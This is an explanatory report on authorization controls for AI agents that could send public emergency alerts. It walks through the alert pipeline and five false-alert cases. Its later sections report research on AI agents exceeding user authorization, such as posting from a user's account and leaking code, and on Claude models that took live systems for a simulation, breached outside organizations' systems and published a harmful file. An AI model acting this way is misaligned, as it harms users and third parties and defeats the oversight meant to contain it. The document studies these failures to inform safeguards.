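# Authorization controls for AI agents that can issue public alerts

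## How a public alert is sent, and where an AI agent could take part

A public alert is an official message that warns people in a particular area of a threat and usually tells them what to do. In the United States, alerts can reach phones through Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) or interrupt radio and television programs through the Emergency Alert System (EAS). Officials use them for wildfires, floods, chemical releases, active shooters and abducted children. An alert goes out within seconds, and nobody can take it back once people have read it, so it matters who may send one and what checks come first.

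Those checks were developed for human operators. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text, could in principle do much of an operator's work, including sending the alert. Authorization controls are the permissions, confirmations, second approvals and correction procedures that would govern such an agent.

Alerting can fail through false alerts or missed alerts. A false alert reaches people who are not under the threat it describes, either because the threat does not exist, as with Hawaii's missile warning in January 2018, or because it is somewhere else, as when a flood warning for one valley goes to a whole county. A missed alert is never sent or goes out too late to help. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) reports that state and local officials in Louisiana, Mississippi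 and Alabama sent no EAS alerts about Hurricane Katrina before it made landfall in 2005, though the National Weather Service did issue warnings. Some officials reportedly hold back because they fear causing panic. A control that makes sending harder will stop some false alerts but will also delay or block some real ones.

### From hazard report to phone

*Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, the technical standard for alert messages from the nonprofit standards body OASIS, gives the example of an industrial site that is on fire and may explode. The incident commander wants everyone within half a mile to leave. People under the smoke, for several miles downwind, should stay indoors, and aircraft near the fire should stay above 2,500 feet.

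In the United States, the commander needs an alerting authority, a public body with permission to send official emergency alerts. There are more than 1,600 of these, from federal agencies to counties and tribes, according to *Alerting Authorities* by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA calls the person who composes and issues the message under the authority's plans and policies the alert originator. An official decides whether to send the alert, but in a small office at night that official may well also be the originator.

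The operator writes, targets and sends an alert using alert origination software, which each authority buys for itself. FEMA's *IPAWS OPEN Interface Design Guide* (2024), a draft manual for programmers, requires vendors to test their products against the federal system, but FEMA does not certify or endorse any of them. Vendors and their customers therefore decide much of the design of warning screens and approval steps.

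When the operator presses send, the message goes to IPAWS, the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System, which FEMA runs. IPAWS accepts alerts from authorities and passes them to broadcasters, phone carriers and other outlets. Its checks run roughly as follows:

1. The origination software signs the message with a digital certificate that FEMA has issued, and IPAWS verifies the certificate and the signature.
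2. IPAWS confirms that the message follows the required format.
3. For each channel the operator has chosen, IPAWS looks up whether this sender may use this event code (the type of emergency) and this geocode (the place).
4. If a code fails for one channel, IPAWS rejects the message for that channel only and returns an error number. Number 615, for instance, means that the signer may not send that type of event to phones.

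All of this concerns who is sending and in what form. None of it concerns whether there is a fire.

The phone carriers then broadcast the message from cell towers to capable phones in the target area, with no sign-up needed. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates this stage, and its *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026) sets out the current rules. A WEA message can be up to 360 characters long. Carriers must cover the whole target area and may overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile, but they only have to approximate the area for older networks, older phones and phones with location services switched off. Even an alert with a precisely drawn target area may therefore reach some people it does not concern.

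Broadcasters collect the message from IPAWS over the internet and also monitor one another's transmissions, so an alert passes from station to station in what the FCC calls a daisy chain. Their equipment uses geocodes to pick out the alerts for their area.

In practice, a carrier or station cannot stop an alert that looks wrong, because neither EAS nor WEA gives participants discretion to question whether an alert is erroneous. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), the FCC's account of that incident to the Senate, reports that the four nationwide carriers serving the state transmitted the alert within seconds, and so did most of the broadcasters. Relaying state and local alerts is voluntary for broadcasters, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but stations make that choice in advance, in their equipment settings. The few that did not relay Hawaii's alert had not set their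 equipment to forward such messages automatically. Nobody at those stations had spotted the mistake, and McGinnis described the settings as something to fix.

Any check that catches a mistaken alert before the public sees it must therefore happen at origination, before the authority sends the message. In June 2026, the FCC proposed requiring authentication of every EAS alert before transmission. This would help against hijackers, but it would not stop a genuine sender from issuing a mistaken alert.

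### The Common Alerting Protocol

Every message that enters IPAWS uses the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), a shared format that lets one alert go out over phones, broadcasts, sirens and road signs at once. A CAP message is made up of labeled fields, four of which determine most of what happens to the alert.

| Field | What it holds | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Actual, Exercise, Test, System or Draft | Whether recipients should act on the message |
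| Message type | Alert, Update, Cancel, Acknowledgement or Error | Whether it starts a warning, replaces one or withdraws one |
| Area | A written description, with optional map shapes or place codes | Who receives it |
| Expiry | A date and time | When the warning lapses |

A single word in the status field distinguishes a drill from an emergency. This field is easy to confuse with the software's mode, which determines whether a sent alert reaches the public (live mode) or not (training mode). FEMA issues different certificates for its test and production systems, so who receives a message depends on which system the software sends it to as well as on the message's status.

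An update or cancellation must refer to the earlier message by its sender, identifier and time sent, so an operator or agent needs those details to withdraw an alert.

Senders usually set the alert area with a polygon, a map outline that determines who receives the alert. OASIS requires at least four coordinate pairs, the last identical to the first, so the simplest valid shape is a triangle. If a message contains several shapes, the alert targets all of them combined, so a stray extra polygon can add recipients but never remove any. The written description of the area is in a separate field, and the format doesn't require it to match the polygon, so the text can name one neighborhood while the polygon covers a county.

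An expiry time is optional in the international standard, and if the sender leaves it out, each receiving system may apply its own policy. The expiry time matters because some carriers repeat alerts to reach people who enter the area later. In 2021 letters to the FCC, AT&T said it repeated messages every 60 seconds, and Verizon said it repeated them once, after a minute.

CAP also requires the sender to choose codes for urgency, severity and certainty. The certainty code "Likely" means a probability above about 50 percent. The sender can choose "Unknown" but cannot leave any of the three blank.

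### Permission and approval

Canada's system, Alert Ready, has the same structure, but a private company, Pelmorex, runs the central aggregator, a role FEMA has in the United States. Authorized issuers enter alerts into the aggregator, which passes them to broadcasters, wireless carriers and other distributors exactly as the issuer wrote them. The issuer remains responsible for the content.

A permission is a standing rule on which alerts a sender may issue, while an approval is a decision to allow one particular alert. The Government of Ontario's investigation of a false nuclear alert, sent by the province's emergency operations center in January 2020, illustrates the difference. The duty officer had permission because the software let a single user draft and send an alert. Staff had a common understanding about who should approve an alert first, but the written alerting policy did not include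 it and the software did not enforce it.

IPAWS, too, enforces permissions and knows nothing of approvals. Its lookup of event and place codes can stop a county from alerting the next state. It cannot establish whether the county's emergency manager agreed to this message, and CAP has a field for the sender but no dedicated field for an approver. An authority that wants approvals has to build them into its own software and procedures. (The legal side of permissions comes up under "Limits on which alerts an agent may send".)

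### Five tasks an agent could perform

An AI agent could detect a hazard, interpret reports about it, draft the alert text, choose the area to alert, or send the alert. The risks of these tasks differ enough that an authority could reasonably allow some and forbid others.

**Detecting a hazard** was the first task to be automated. One scenario behind CAP describes a beach where tsunami sensors compare readings, set off the sirens themselves and send a summary to regional and national networks. The U.S. Geological Survey's automatic earthquake alerts put the same idea into practice. Such systems can follow rules that engineers set in advance, without a language model, so their success is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a garbled phone call about smoke.

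**Interpreting reports** is closer to that phone call. Somebody has to work out what is happening, and where, from emergency calls, social media posts and field messages. Texas A&M Stories' *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes a university system that filters and categorizes disaster, weather and humanitarian reports so that emergency staff can find what they need. Its output goes to a person, but an error at this stage is hard to catch later because every later step depends on the interpretation. If the underlying report was misread, the alert is false even if it is well written and its polygon is carefully drawn.

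**Drafting the text** has attracted a lot of the research. The case for it is that people are not very good at it. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave out information the public needs. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management*, a survey from 2025| 

of work in the field, describes systems in which a fixed rule raises the alarm from streaming data and a language model then writes the warning.

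Two research datasets show progress in using language models to draft warnings. *CrisiText* (2025) trained models to write English warnings, which typically consist of a sentence on the threat and a sentence on what to do. Including earlier messages from the same crisis in the training helped, but including FEMA's writing instructions did not. The tests scored drafts partly on their overlap with reference messages and partly on ratings from another language model. Neither method measures whether residents would understand the warning or act on it. *CrisiLangs* (2026) extends the approach to five languages, with native speakers translating and adapting the example warnings. One aim is to generate messages directly in each language instead of sending civilians automatic translations.

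A university team in Austin surveyed speakers of Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese and Korean about AI-written emergency communication, then compared engagement with human-written and AI-written content. One of the researchers told Texas Connect (2025) that "trust and receptivity to AI is not uniform across populations."

**Choosing the area** means deciding who gets the message, and a mistake produces a false alert, a missed alert, or both. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot-made graphic, not an official alert, of where a jet of high winds might threaten the coast. The manager wanted local people to focus on the risk to their county, and the chatbot produced a graphic with that emphasis. It "was not meteorologically accurate", the disaster expert Laura Myers told Bittle. Drawing an alert polygon requires the same kind of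 judgment about who is in danger.

**Sending** is fundamentally different from the first four tasks, which can all end in a draft rather than a public alert. No alerting authority is known to let a language-model agent send public alerts on its own.

That absence should be treated with some caution because it is hard to see from outside how agencies actually use AI. Bittle reports that most emergency management agencies bar their staff from using generative AI, yet Myers and most other experts think its use is already pervasive in state and local offices. Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, counted 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that could support the field, and judged that most state and local offices were still in the earliest stages of adoption. They cataloged products for sale and did not observe which ones particular offices use.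 They also found that most of the products stop working when the internet connection fails, which is a serious defect in a tool that must issue warnings during a disaster.

Governments are still working out what role they want AI to have. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *EMOTR Summary Report* describes research that the Department of Homeland Security is funding into where AI might help emergency operations centers. *FCC Told To Take Care When Adding AI To Public Alerts* (Dreid, 2025) reports that one California county has urged the FCC to be careful about using AI in public alerts.

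The technical step from drafting an alert to sending it is short. FEMA describes checks of the certificate, signature, format and codes. An agent working inside an authority's origination software, under that authority's certificate, could pass all of them as easily as an employee does.

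## How five false alerts were sent

Employees with valid certificates have already sent false alerts that passed every one of those checks. IPAWS accepted Hawaii's missile warning in 2018 and a misdirected wildfire warning in Los Angeles in 2025 because each was a well-formed message signed by a genuine authority that was entitled to send it. Ontario, the United Arab Emirates and Washington State have also had false alerts. The five went wrong at different points between the first report of a hazard and the broadcast, so a control that would have stopped one might not have stopped another.

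### Hawaii: a drill mistaken for an attack

By January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had spent months rehearsing for a ballistic missile attack. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, by an FCC attorney (Wiley, 2018), gives the fullest account of what followed. Each drill began with a mock call from United States Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real launch, and ended with a test message that was supposed to stop at FEMA's IPAWS gateway. To make the drills more realistic, the agency regularly ran them without telling the warning officers in advance, while other emergency agencies usually schedule theirs.

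Early on January 13, the midnight shift completed a drill without trouble. Its supervisor then decided to run another during the 8 a.m. shift change, because it was hard to respond well at that time and the day shift could use the practice. McGinnis told the Senate that the supervisor mentioned the plan to the incoming day supervisor only minutes beforehand and put nothing in writing. The day supervisor assumed the drill was for the officers going home, and so was not in the watch center when it began.

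At 8:05, the midnight supervisor phoned the watch center, posing as Pacific Command, and played a recording that three warning officers heard over a speakerphone. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise." The middle should have followed the standard drill script, but it used the wording of a real missile alert, including the sentence "this is not a drill."

The officer at the alerting terminal later wrote that they had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise." They opened a drop-down menu that listed live and test templates together and picked the live missile alert. When the software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", they clicked yes. The message went out across the state at 8:07. The Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* reproduces its text: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII.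 SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The agency took 38 minutes to issue a correction over the same systems.

*All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018) identifies the alert as a Civil Danger Warning, an event code that Hawaii evidently had permission to use.

The software's question was a poor check because its wording was the same for tests and live alerts, and it gave the officer no further chance to read the text. Test and live alerts also shared one interface and one login, whereas Wiley found that most of the industry uses a separate login domain or application for each. But if the officer's account is true, a much better prompt would also have failed. Somebody who believes a missile is coming wants to send a live alert to the whole state, and a warning that they were about to do so would only reassure them that they had picked the right template.

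That account is open to doubt because the officer refused to speak to the FCC, which had to rely on a written statement passed on by the agency. In late January, Wiley said the investigators could not fully judge whether the officer had believed in the attack or had meant to send a test and picked the wrong template. In the officer's favor, they had correctly remembered hearing "this is not a drill." MPR News (2018), however, reported that the preliminary findings ruled out an accidental menu choice, and the FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, stated that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real." The distinction matters because clearer menus might prevent an accidental selection but cannot correct an officer's false belief that an attack is real.

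Other officers in the room could have corrected the mistake. Those who heard the recording said they had understood that it was an exercise. They didn't intervene, apparently because sending a message was part of the drill and nothing looked wrong to them. The first sign that the message was live came at 8:08, when the alert sounded on the sender's own phone.

McGinnis argued that requiring a second warning officer to sign off would have prevented the alert, because only the sender was mistaken. The argument is convincing, but it depends on who the second officer is. A colleague in the watch center had heard the word "exercise," but a supervisor at home, asked for approval over the phone, might have heard only that Pacific Command had called about a missile.

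Hawaii decided to require two credentialed officers to validate every alert and test only after its false alert in January 2018. According to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*, the state's inquiry attributed the false alert to management controls and software design as well as human factors. AP's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018) reports that the FCC's final report advised agencies not to use the phrase "this is not a drill" in drills.

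### Ontario: the live system mistaken for the training system

The duty officer who sent Ontario's nuclear alert on January 12, 2020 thought they were practicing.

The Government of Ontario found that the duty officer at the provincial emergency operations center had to log in to the live version of Alert Ready at every shift change to confirm that it worked, and then log out. The officer then had to log in to the training version, write or load a message, and send it. The training system did not transmit the message after the final prompt.

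Two officers began this routine at 7:00 that morning. One of them logged in to the live system, believed they had switched to the training system, and loaded a ready-made message about the Pickering Nuclear Generating Station. The public received it at 7:23. The officer realized the mistake at once and was on the phone to a supervisor by 7:25, but a second alert telling people about the error took 108 minutes to go out.

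The training system was designed to simulate the live one, so the two looked much alike. They used the same login and could be open on one device at the same time. They differed mainly in font, background color and the words "live" and "training". Both loaded identical templates, and the training copies had no "exercise" label. Neither system let the user preview the finished alert.

The live system did have extra safeguards. Its prompts indicated that a live alert would go out if the user continued, it had a final confirmation that the training system lacked, and it required the user to enter their password again. The officer went through all of it. This is better evidence about confirmation steps than anything from Hawaii, because Ontario's prompts gave the officer the very fact they had wrong. The officer may not have read them, or may have read them as part of the simulation. (The research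 on such prompts comes up under "Test modes, templates and confirmation screens".)

The slip was far more serious than it had to be because the center's only templates were for nuclear alerts. Ontario's nuclear plan called for pre-written bulletins, and the center kept no others. Officers who didn't want to write their own practice message had to load a nuclear one, and the training logs showed that many regularly did. Staff were therefore rehearsing nuclear alerts as part of a daily routine, with the live system in another window.

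The officer who sent the alert was also new and had been working long hours. Both people on duty had about six weeks' experience, and each had completed only one of the two planned weeks of job shadowing because a flood evacuation had interrupted their training. The officer was working a seventh consecutive day and a third consecutive 12-hour shift, and had been on duty for 216 hours in the previous month, against an expected 160. The investigators offered findings like these as context for the error and did not try to estimate how much fatigue contributed.

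Trainees had brought up Hawaii's false alert during their course in November 2019, but nobody gave them specific instructions on how to prevent a repeat. The investigators found no evidence that the province, the system's governing council or Pelmorex had changed anything in response to the Hawaii alert.

A rule requiring a second approver would not have stopped Ontario's false alert if it had existed only in the written procedure. That procedure already told duty officers to verify each request for an alert and to send supervisors a "Heads Up" message. The officer took neither step because they did not think they were issuing an alert.

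A rule built into the software would probably have worked, partly because being asked for an approver would have shown the officer which system they were in. But the obvious person to ask was the other duty officer, who was just as new, was going through the same shift-change routine, and might well have approved what they both took for the morning practice.

A crude automatic check looks more reliable here. The live system could have refused any nuclear alert without a logged request or incident, and on January 12 there was neither.

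### Los Angeles: the right zones, the whole county

In Hawaii and Ontario, the software sent what the operator had told it to send. In Los Angeles it did not.

Los Angeles County was fighting several wildfires at once in January 2025, and its emergency operations center had been active since the morning of January 7. The county described its alerting process in a letter to Representative Robert Garcia (Los Angeles County, 2025). Commanders in the field decided which areas needed a warning and identified them by standard evacuation zone. A representative of the operations center, posted with the commanders, passed the request to the center's alerting unit. The unit's staff selected the zones in Genasys ALERT, the county's alert origination software, and sent the message.

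The county had adopted the zones partly to avoid targeting errors. Previously, operators drew areas on a map by hand and moved files between several systems, a method the county called "highly subjective, time-consuming, and prone to errors."

At 3:56 p.m. on January 9, staff sent a warning intended for the area around the Kenneth Fire. They had targeted it correctly, but the polygon marking that area was missing from the message sent, and the warning reached a county of about 10 million people. The county was not aware of the software showing staff any anomaly while they drafted and sent the message. Staff discovered the error only after the alert was public.

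Losing its polygon can make an alert larger, because a message that still has the county's place code is a valid alert for the entire county. IPAWS would have no grounds to reject it, since Los Angeles County is allowed to send alerts to the whole county.

Genasys, the vendor, traced the fault to version 2 of its user interface but could not reproduce it. The county had the state's emergency services office issue its phone alerts from January 10, then returned to Genasys on January 30, after the vendor had added safeguards and run tests. The county has since sent several phone alerts without error, but this is only weak evidence that such a rare fault is gone, because the county had also sent dozens without incident during the January fires.

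One of the new safeguards is a prompt that warns the user when an alert is about to go county-wide. Los Angeles County does not specify whether the software checks the zones the operator selected or the finished message just before transmission. Checking the selected zones would not have triggered a warning on January 9, because they were correct. Checking the finished message would probably have caught the problem, provided that the polygon was already missing by then. Because nobody can reproduce the fault, it is hard to be sure where the check belongs.

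A second approver would probably have approved the alert too, because they would have looked at the same screen and seen the right zones. This is a shared error, a mistake that two approvers both make because they rely on the same evidence, screen or reasoning. A second person could have caught it only by checking something else, such as a map drawn from the outgoing message.

Over the next few days, some phones in the county received old alerts again, even though no alert was active in IPAWS. These "echoes" included messages from other authorities. Federal officials initially said that phone network equipment had stored the messages and released them when its power came back. If so, no control over the sender, whether a person or an AI agent, could have prevented the echoes.

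### United Arab Emirates: an unexplained malfunction

False missile warnings went out in the United Arab Emirates on June 26, 2026, and the public explanation was a technical malfunction. That could mean a faulty sensor feed, a test message that entered the live system, software that sent an alert nobody had requested, or a network that repeated an old alert, as in Los Angeles. Each would need a different control, since a confirmation screen, for example, can't stop an alert that goes out without an operator.

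The word "malfunction" does not establish that automated equipment in the Emirates issued the warnings with no person involved. On the morning of Ontario's false alert, staff told some of the officials who called that there had been a technical malfunction, and a supervisor texted the deputy solicitor general that the cause was human error or malfunction. In fact, one person had been in the wrong system. If the equipment in the Emirates did issue the warnings by itself, the case would be the closest of the five to an AI agent acting alone.

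### Washington State: a real warning for somewhere else

At about 7 p.m. on Sunday, November 29, 2026, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck off Alaska's Aleutian Islands. The National Weather Service issued a tsunami warning for the area, which reached the alert center of Washington State's Emergency Management Division. Staff there set off the tsunami sirens along the Washington coast. OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026) confirms that the Weather Service never issued a tsunami warning for Washington.

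In Ilwaco, a small coastal city, cars filled the hill where a council member lives, and there were reports of gridlock and minor collisions. Grays Harbor County's emergency line received more than 900 calls, according to KIRO 7's *Grays Harbor County says tsunami sirens sounded in error after Alaska earthquake* (2026).

The federal tsunami center does not control these sirens. Its warning coordinator, Dave Snider, told reporters that states and communities set their own siren policy. The decision to sound an alarm in Washington over a warning about Alaska was therefore the state's alone.

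State staff set off sirens for a coast that was not under any warning, and officials have described the mistake in two slightly different ways. The state's spokesperson, Karina Shagren, said that staff "saw the warning and activated the sirens before fully understanding the warning." In her account, staff had the information they needed and misread it. Grays Harbor County said that the state acted on an initial warning for parts of Alaska, before anyone had determined the full scope of the threat. A better check of the bulletin would address a misreading, but if the information was still incomplete, staff needed to wait for more. The state has promised a review, which may settle which account is right.

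Staff had time to check. *When the Sirens Are Not a Test* (Nutting, 2026) points out that a tsunami from Alaska takes at least three and a half hours to reach Washington, and a call to the tsunami center would have taken very little of that time. One possible reason for the haste is that the coast also faces a much faster threat. An earthquake in the Cascadia Subduction Zone, a fault off the Pacific Northwest, could send waves ashore in 10 to 20 minutes. Staff who prepare for that may well learn to sound the sirens before checking.

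It is unclear whether a second approver would have stopped the sirens. Shagren spoke of "folks" with the best intentions, which suggests more than one person took part. Two people reading the same bulletin in a hurry could easily both misread it.

An automatic check is much more likely to work. Software could compare the places named in a tsunami warning with the sirens' locations, and prompt the operator to confirm if none of them match. It would have to skip this check for local earthquakes, when a delay of even a few minutes could lead to deaths.

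### What would have stopped them

The five failures can be classified as a wrong belief (Hawaii), a wrong mode (Ontario), a wrong area (Los Angeles), a malfunction (the Emirates) and a wrong interpretation (Washington). The labels overlap a little, because a malfunction also caused the Los Angeles alert to go to the wrong area.

Staff in both Hawaii and Washington believed the public was in danger, but they had different evidence. Washington's staff had an accurate bulletin and could have caught their mistake by rereading it. Hawaii's officer had heard a staged call that included the text of a real alert, and needed to check with someone else, such as Pacific Command, which already knew there had been no launch.

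Confirmation screens work poorly in these cases because they check whether the operator means to send the alert. The operators in Hawaii, Washington and Los Angeles did mean to, and those in Los Angeles had also chosen the correct area. Ontario was the only case where the operator did not intend to alert the public, and the prompts failed there anyway.

This sample is biased against prompts, though, because when a prompt makes an operator cancel, no false alert goes out and nobody investigates. The five alerts therefore cannot show how often prompts work. The claim that a second approver would have caught the errors in Hawaii and Ontario is also untested, because neither required one.

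Replacing the operator with an AI agent would change the odds of each mistake, and not always for the better. An agent with a full transcript of the Hawaii call would have read the word "exercise" six times, but it would still have had to choose between that and "this is not a drill." In Ontario, an agent would not have been tired, but it could still have been connected to the wrong system. In Los Angeles, an agent using the same software would presumably have chosen the same correct zones and sent the same county-wide alert.

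The table assumes a confirmation screen that clearly shows the sender the text, area and mode; software that requires a second approver; and an automatic check that compares the outgoing alert with a separate record. Its entries are judgments about what would probably have happened.

| Case and failure | Confirmation screen | Second approver | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 2018: wrong belief | No. The officer meant to send a live alert. | Yes, if the approver had heard the whole recording. | Only with a source other than the phone call, such as a register of drills in progress. |
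| Ontario, 2020: wrong mode | Probably not. The officer continued past live-alert prompts and a password request. | Probably, unless the approver also took it for practice. | Yes, if the software refused nuclear alerts with no logged incident. |
| Los Angeles, 2025: wrong area | Only if it showed the area in the outgoing message. | No, if the approver saw the same screen as the sender. | Yes, if it compared the outgoing area with the selected zones after the polygon went missing. |
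| United Arab Emirates, 2026: malfunction | Unknown. No, if the system sent the warnings without an operator. | Unknown, for the same reason. | Unknown. It depends on which component failed. |
| Washington State, 2026: wrong interpretation | Unlikely. Staff meant to sound the sirens. | Uncertain. Several people may have shared the mistake. | Yes. The warning did not cover Washington. |

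## How AI agents exceed or misread their authority

No AI agent is known to have taken part in any of the five false alerts, so evidence about how one would use an operator's powers has to come from other settings. An agent may act without authorization, or it may act within its authority but on a mistaken understanding of events.

### Doing more than the user asked

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases in which an AI agent went beyond what its user had asked for. In one, a user wanted help with a programming error and let the agent consult an online forum. The agent posted a reply there from the user's account, which the user had never agreed to. When the researchers recreated the case, the agent's reply included sensitive code, and the agent then reported the correct fix.

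The researchers turned these cases into 286 tasks in ten fields, including office work, finance and healthcare. Each task has an instruction from the user, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that would exceed the user's authorization. A run counts as a violation if the agent takes any listed action, even if no harm follows. The test environment did not block these actions, because the researchers wanted to see whether agents would refrain on their own. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused any listed action it proposed.

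Every task also put some pressure on the agent. The instruction might be vague, or an old order might still look valid. Sometimes the proper route took more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or somebody without authority insisted that a step was urgent. An alerting agent would meet all of these pressures, and would probably meet the last one whenever a fire chief from the next county called.

Another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the full record of each run. A person who labeled 100 runs without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on 97. In one disagreement, an agent told to send performance dates to a booking agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The person called this a violation, but the AI judge did not. People could disagree in the same way about an agent that adds a sentence of its own advice to an approved warning.

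Zhang and colleagues found that AI agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions). Rates across the 24 combinations ranged from 10.5%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, for the Chinese model GLM 5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorization in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's framework and 18.9% in Anthropic's, so an alerting authority could not rely on a model's published rate without testing the model in its own software.

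More reasoning did not consistently help. The overall rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, and rates for individual combinations rose or fell by up to about six percentage points. The most capable agents were also not the most obedient. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks, matching the best of the other agents, but had the highest rates of completing tasks while overstepping. A vendor that tests only whether its agent produces a good alert would miss this kind of failure.

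A comparison of 91 matched pairs of tasks found no clear evidence that agents take more care when more is at stake. The violation rate was 17.9% when the forbidden action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. None of those harms was nearly as serious as a false evacuation order for a city, so the result is only weak evidence that agents would be no more careful with public alerts.

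Asking the user looks more promising. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they checked with the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and field. This does not prove that asking prevents violations, because agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are easier to see. The simulated user was also always available, whereas an emergency manager may be unreachable at night. Without prompting, agents asked in only 31.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in 8.3%.

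Zhang and colleagues overgeneralize from their results when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one of them. They built the tasks from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and they removed the technical barriers. The ten fields they covered did not include emergency management, and no run was meant to last more than five minutes. Newer models may also do better. However, the count includes only violations listed for each task, so it may miss others.

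The 19.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an alerting agent would send something without permission. The finding that every combination overstepped some of the time does carry over. Telling an agent to draft alerts and never send them is a weak safeguard if the agent is also able to send them.

### Taking a live system for a simulation

Ontario's duty officer sent a real alert while believing they were practicing. AI models have made a similar mistake, even though they had more evidence and more time to consider it.

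In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents from security exercises involving its Claude models. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems. In the most serious case, a model also published a harmful file on a public service. The service removed the file within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it.

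Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It first treated them mainly as operational failures in which the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September it had concluded that this explanation was too generous and that the models' reasoning was biased toward conclusions that allowed them to continue.

The best evidence comes from the most serious incident. Investigators showed each piece of output the model had received, on its own, to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified about 1% of them as real in its written reasoning. The model could interpret the output correctly, but it had started from the assumption that this was an exercise and interpreted nearly everything that followed to fit.

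Investigators then replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model mentioned that possibility more often but continued about as often as before. It abandoned its approach only when a line of output included an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet.

An agent told that it is in training mode, but mistakenly connected to the live system, might explain away the same on-screen cues that failed to stop Ontario's officer. Alerting authorities run drills constantly, so an agent in an alert center would often be told, truthfully, that its actions had no real effect.

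Another model in the incidents correctly recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched that of the fictional target. An alerting agent could make a similar mistake about permission. If the software accepts a neighboring county's place code, the agent might infer that it is allowed to alert that county.

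Reminders about scope helped, but their effect weakened within a few turns. Investigators inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next step, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. This was a hard test because the replays started close to harmful actions the model had already chosen. Still, a rule that appears once at the top of an agent's instructions may have little effect by the time the agent is ready to send an alert.

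Giving a model a way to end the task helped more. Investigators told one model that it could stop the exercise without penalty if a fault made the task impossible. It always did so in replays from around the time its original target went offline, but only 40% of the time in replays from later, when it was weighing whether its surroundings were real. For an alerting agent, the equivalent would be a standard way to report that it cannot confirm a hazard and to hand the decision to a person.

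The incidents are an imperfect guide to alerting because the models had been told to break into a system, the usual safeguards were off, and the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, and a search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe. In a simulated replica of the worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

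AI agents can also exceed their authority without a faulty belief about their setting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave a model internet access and the model took unauthorized actions online.

In Hawaii, the officer mistook a drill for an attack. An agent that has seen hundreds of drills could make the opposite mistake, dismissing a real attack as another exercise and failing to issue an alert. The Anthropic incidents don't show how likely that is.

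### Guessing when the facts run out

An agent that stays within its permissions and correctly treats the system as live can still invent a detail. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures a similar failure in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests models with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined to answer.

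Leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. In late October, the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and the older GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it doesn't answer correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 answers about two-thirds of all the questions correctly, so a rate of 50% means it answers about one in six wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% correctly and about one in twenty wrongly. The two models know roughly similar amounts and differ mainly in how often they guess when they don't know the answer.

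Hazard reports are often ambiguous. Suppose a caller reports smoke "by the school on Mill Road," and Mill Road has two schools. An agent that guesses will pick one, draw a polygon around it and write a confident warning. Nothing in the finished alert will show that the location was a guess. The alert has a certainty field, but an agent inclined to guess may well enter "Likely" when "Unknown" would be accurate.

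This is an extrapolation. The benchmark tests recall of facts, and a model that guesses about case law might be more careful when handling an emergency call. A low guessing rate is not necessarily safe, because an agent that refuses to act on any incomplete report would miss real emergencies. Officials often have to warn people before they know everything, so they need an agent to state clearly which facts are missing, which the benchmark does not measure.

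### Where human review failed in Baltimore County

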